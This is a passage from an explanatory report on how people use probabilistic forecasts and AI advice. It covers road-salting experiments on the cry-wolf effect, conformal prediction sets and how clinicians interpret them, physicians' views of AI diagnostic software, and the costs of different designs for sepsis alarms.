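| With probability | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Students who saw a probability or frequency made better decisions overall and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature. Advice on when to salt the roads brought no reliable improvement, although following it would have given perfect results. When the forecasts became less accurate, students without probabilities salted less often, while those with probabilities salted more often, which was the right response to the higher risk of freezing.

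The last column shows that on days when the risk was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability were the least likely to salt. When asked about their strategy, those who gave a probability cut-off put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 students who saw probabilities or frequencies said they had compared the two costs. A nurse who sees a 15% risk of sepsis might similarly think it too low to act on, even if the hospital's threshold is 10%.

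The kind of forecast made no significant difference to the decisions of the other 134 students, who saw the poor forecasts first. Even after the forecasts improved, these students' trust stayed lower than that of students who had started with good forecasts.

LeClerc then tried to make the advice more persuasive. Some students read how the 17% threshold followed from the costs, and others read that the advice would pay off in the long run even if it was sometimes wrong. Neither explanation raised trust or lowered the expected cost of decisions. A third experiment gave students both advice and a probability or frequency. Their expected cost was $1,034 or $1,054 a day, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature and $924 for perfect decisions. LeClerc recommends giving people both advice and a probability. But no group saw the probability without advice, so the experiment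 doesn't show what the advice added. Students who had both still left 51% to 60% of the days with a 17–23% risk unsalted, about the same as the 55% for students who saw only the temperature.

### Testing the cry-wolf effect directly

A further salting experiment, which LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%. Different groups, with 388 students in all, received advice based on different thresholds over 60 days, 18 of which had freezing nights:

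| Advice to salt from a risk of | Days with that advice | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Expected cost per day if followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $962.50 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $920.00 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $962.50 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,137.50 |

Students trusted the advice more when there were fewer false alarms. They followed it most closely when its threshold was 20% or 30%. Their decisions improved as the threshold rose from 10% to 30%, then got worse at 40%. So a threshold somewhat above the theoretical best may do no harm if it makes people more willing to follow the advice, but a much higher one leaves too many events without a warning. Students who saw the probability along with the advice trusted it more, followed it more and made better decisions.

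The cry-wolf effect in the study was moderate, according to PR Newswire's press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The share of false alarms varied only from 53% to 68%, well below the 89% in the San Francisco audit of heart monitors, so the effect could be larger for heart monitors. However, LeClerc cites field research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. A false alarm may reduce trust less when people can see why it happened, or when the danger is obviously serious.

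### What a probability is worth to someone with other information

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, offer a way to compare different forms of AI advice before testing them on people. It has three steps:

1. Work out the expected cost for an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each outcome is and must treat every case alike.
2. Work out the expected cost for the same person after they see the advice and interpret it perfectly.
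3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The result is the most that the advice could be worth.

In the earlier example of a ward where 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, model A's probabilities reduce the loss from 2,700 with no alarms to 1,700, so they are worth up to 1,000. Giving every patient the prediction set "no sepsis" would be worth nothing, despite its 97% coverage, because the set is the same for everyone.

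Hullman and colleagues expect automation to do better than a person who has no additional information, since many studies have found that people make worse predictions than statistical models given the same information. A hospital might still keep a doctor in charge for legal reasons.

The case for involving a doctor is stronger if the doctor has information that the model lacks. Suppose the model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 8%, and the doctor notices that the patient is confused. If confusion is three times as common in similar patients with sepsis as in those without it, the risk rises to about 21%, well above the alarm threshold of 10%. A doctor who saw only that no alarm had sounded couldn't combine the two pieces of evidence. But if the 8% estimate already accounts for the confusion because the model's input included the nurse's notes, the doctor would be counting it twice.

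### How people use prediction sets

Because a prediction set contains no probabilities, two sensible people can draw different conclusions from the same set. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 27% chance of no infection, a 70% chance of an infection without sepsis and a 3% chance of sepsis. The software then gives a 95% prediction set containing the last two. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which people might use it:

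| Strategy | Implied risk of sepsis | Decision at costs of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that one's own diagnosis, infection without sepsis, is in the set | Unchanged, 3% | Silence |
| Divide 95% between the members in proportion to one's earlier beliefs | 3.9% | Silence |
| Treat the members as equally likely | 50% | Alarm |
| Prepare for the worst member | Not needed | Alarm |
| Look up past patients with the same set, of whom 15%, say, had sepsis | 15% | Alarm |

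The fifth strategy is best for someone who relies on the set alone, but few doctors would have such a record. If they did, the software could simply show them the 15%.

Hullman and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that high coverage is enough. People easily read 95% coverage as the chance that the set in front of them contains the correct answer, although it is an average over many cases. Even researchers misread 95% confidence intervals this way. Most methods also guarantee coverage first and then try to make the sets useful, but a doctor might prefer a system that puts usefulness first.

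Evidence from people who have used prediction sets is mixed. In an image-labelling experiment that Hullman and colleagues attribute to Zhang and co-workers, some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options before looking closely. Some seem to have treated the set as evidence for labels outside it that resembled its members. That could help if the set had narrowly missed the right label, but it contradicts the set's stated meaning. Doctors interviewed in other research said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

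Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any label. This suggests that people often chose labels outside good sets for bad reasons. The same restriction could be dangerous in a hospital. If the sets included sepsis for only 40% of septic patients, as in the earlier example, a doctor who had to choose from them would misdiagnose at least 60% of those patients. Hullman and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level or method from a single experiment.

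### Software that always gives an answer

Some doctors object that current software never expresses doubt. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had used AI in their work. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians repeatedly said that AI tends to give an answer even when they would remain unsure or consider several possibilities, which can create a false impression of certainty.

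Another radiologist expected AI to detect almost every cancer but also to flag many things that were not cancer. Physicians worried that such false alarms would lead to further tests and damage trust, especially if patients saw the results without an explanation. They trusted AI least in doubtful cases, where they thought it would be most valuable.

A stated probability or an option to defer would address part of the complaint, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for a mistake. Patients wanted a physician to remain accountable, while physicians were uneasy about being held responsible for software they could not inspect or change. Koshmanova and colleagues asked about opinions and a planned tool, so their interviews don't show whether doctors would make better decisions if the software reported its uncertainty.

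### Showing the probability or only using it

A hospital could show staff the probability, or use it only to decide which alarms to send. Suppose a calibrated model gives 40 patients a 50% risk of sepsis and another 200 patients a 12% risk. The hospital can send the same kind of alarm for all 240 patients, send it only for the 40, or send alarms for the 40 and lower-grade warnings for the 200. Everyone else's risk is too low for an alarm under any of these designs, so they can be left out of the comparison.

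| Design | Who responds | False alarms acted on | Missed cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for all 240 | Staff respond to all | 196 | 0 | 1,960 |
| Alarm for all 240 | Staff respond to two-thirds | 131 | 15 | 2,630 |
| Alarm for the 40 only | Staff respond to all | 20 | 24 | 2,360 |
| Alarm for 40, warning for 200 | Staff respond to all alarms and a third of warnings | 79 | 16 | 2,230 |

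Raising an alarm for everyone above the 10% threshold has the lowest cost if staff always respond. The stricter design is better if staff respond to all of its alarms but to fewer than 80% of those raised at the 10% threshold. This explains why the high threshold succeeded in the Berlin follow-up.

Adding warnings to the stricter design can do harm, even though staff are free to ignore them, because reading them takes time. If each warning adds a loss of 2, the 200 warnings add 400, which cancels the whole benefit even if staff act on all of them. The lower grade could also make staff less responsive to the higher one, as may have happened in Berlin, where only about half of the students with four lights reliably acted on warnings that were 50% likely to be correct.

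In the salting experiments, by contrast, students who received only a recommendation often ignored it, and showing them the probability made them trust it more. But seeing a probability also encourages people to use their own threshold for acting, which may be too high. That is reasonable for patients deciding about their own treatment, but less so when a hospital has already decided how to weigh missed cases against false alarms and a nurse unknowingly overrides that decision.

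Whether an alarm should state its probability depends on whether the recipient can get other information. A doctor who can examine the patient has good reason to see the probability, along with a recommendation that reflects how the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms. An operator with a few seconds and no other information would probably do better with fewer, more reliable alarms. Most of the evidence comes from students playing games for small sums, in which the events were far more common than sepsis is on a hospital ward.
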